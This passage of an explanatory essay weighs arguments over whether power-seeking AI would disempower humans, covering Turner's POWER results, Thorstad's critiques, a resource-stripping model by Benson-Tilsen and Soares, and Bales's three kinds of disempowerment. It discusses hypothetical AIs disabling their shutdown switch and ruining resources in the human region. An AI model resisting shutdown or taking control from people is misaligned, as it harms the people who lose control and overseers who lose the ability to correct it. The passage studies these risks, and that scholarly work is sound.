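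This average is too reassuring if people mostly shut down AIs whose goals conflict with their own, because those AIs then gain the most from disabling the switch. On the other side, Thorstad reports the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humans may close off options for the AI by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. How much this matters depends on whether the AI's goals involve other agents.

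### How close do the goals have to be?

In Harris and Suo's nine-cell grid, a correlation of about 0.2 between goals was enough to remove the average conflict. An older model, published by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in 2015 and examined in Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), suggests that goals may need to be much closer. In this model, a superintelligent agent controls a universe of several regions and can move resources between them. If it doesn't care about a region, it will strip that region of its resources whenever doing so gives it something to use elsewhere. If it cares a little, it will still strip the region when the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

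In their example, each region contains bits that are intact, spent or ruined. The agent can ruin an intact bit in one region to get one unit of energy, and use it to restore a spent bit in another. It values each intact bit at its region's weight. If the human region has a weight of 0.9 and another region has a weight of 1, the agent loses 0.9 and gains 1 with every transfer. It therefore ruins every intact bit in the human region, as long as the other region has spent bits to restore, just as it would if the human region had a weight of 0.

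This outcome depends on the agent valuing the thousandth bit as much as the first. Suppose instead that the value of a region grows with the square root of its intact bits, and the agent divides a fixed stock between the two regions. We calculate that it leaves about 45% in the human region if the weight is 0.9, and about 1% if the weight is 0.1. So whether a near miss is nearly as good as a success depends on the form of the goal, which a single measure of similarity doesn't capture.

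Thorstad replies that designers choose the weights. They could give the human region the highest weight, and the agent would move resources towards people. They could also cap how much the agent values each region, or make it avoid acts that people would probably judge catastrophic. He doubts that an AI could be clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand the reasons against doing so.

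The dispute is then about training. Thorstad accepts that AIs sometimes learn the wrong goal. For example, one agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when there were many keys. He argues in his 2026 paper that no known case comes close to the error the argument needs, which is an AI placing far too little value on avoiding human disempowerment. He also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, and it refused for moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model can recognise the moral objection, but weaker evidence about what an AI acting on its own would do.

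An AI may also not need to share all of people's values. Turner quotes Paul Christiano, who argues that many values lead to the same intermediate aims, such as gathering resources. An AI that pursued those aims on people's behalf would leave them with the means to pursue everything else. Heitzig and Potham want their AI to do something similar.

### Is losing POWER the same as disempowerment?

Even if an AI seeks POWER, POWER is scarce and the AI's goals are too different from people's, people don't necessarily lose POWER. The AI might fail, or its gain might come at the expense of other AIs. Turner's conjecture leaves out the second possibility because it considers only one capable AI.

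The last step requires a definition of disempowerment, and Bales distinguishes three. Humans are dominated if AIs have illegitimate power over them, incapacitated if they lose the ability to build flourishing lives, and disenfranchised if they lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Legitimate power doesn't count as domination, so a basketball coach doesn't disempower the players if they have agreed to the coach's power and it serves their interests.

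A large fall in people's POWER is the closest match to incapacitation, but an AI's gain in POWER doesn't imply such a fall. In Thorstad's view, an agent that seeks POWER may be trying to put itself in the best position to help humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. When a commenter suggested that even a friendly AI would take control away from people, Turner replied that building a powerful agent that helps you get what you want is not a catastrophe by his definition, because it doesn't destroy your ability to get it.

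Thorstad goes further and claims that an agent may "seek power" by shutting itself down, if it regards shutdown as best. Under the formal definition of power-seeking, this is true only if the distribution of goals favours shutdown. But this doesn't weaken his main point, since an agent that wants to shut down threatens nobody, however many other goals would favour staying on.

People can be dominated without losing any POWER, since an AI that could overrule them might still always do what they ask. Bales notes that the mere ability to control people can count as domination. He thinks there is a strong case for expecting AIs to have this ability if they become as capable, numerous and well placed as he assumes, so he concentrates on whether they would use it. This dependence on an AI's goodwill affects people's guarantees but not their POWER.

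Whether disenfranchisement lowers people's POWER depends on which goals the distribution contains. Bales imagines that people keep most of the Earth's resources, perhaps because their weapons deter an attack, while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. If the distribution covers only goals about life on Earth, people's POWER may not change. If it includes goals for the rest of the galaxy, people have lost their say in almost everything. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this should count as disempowerment, since people could still build a flourishing civilisation of their own.
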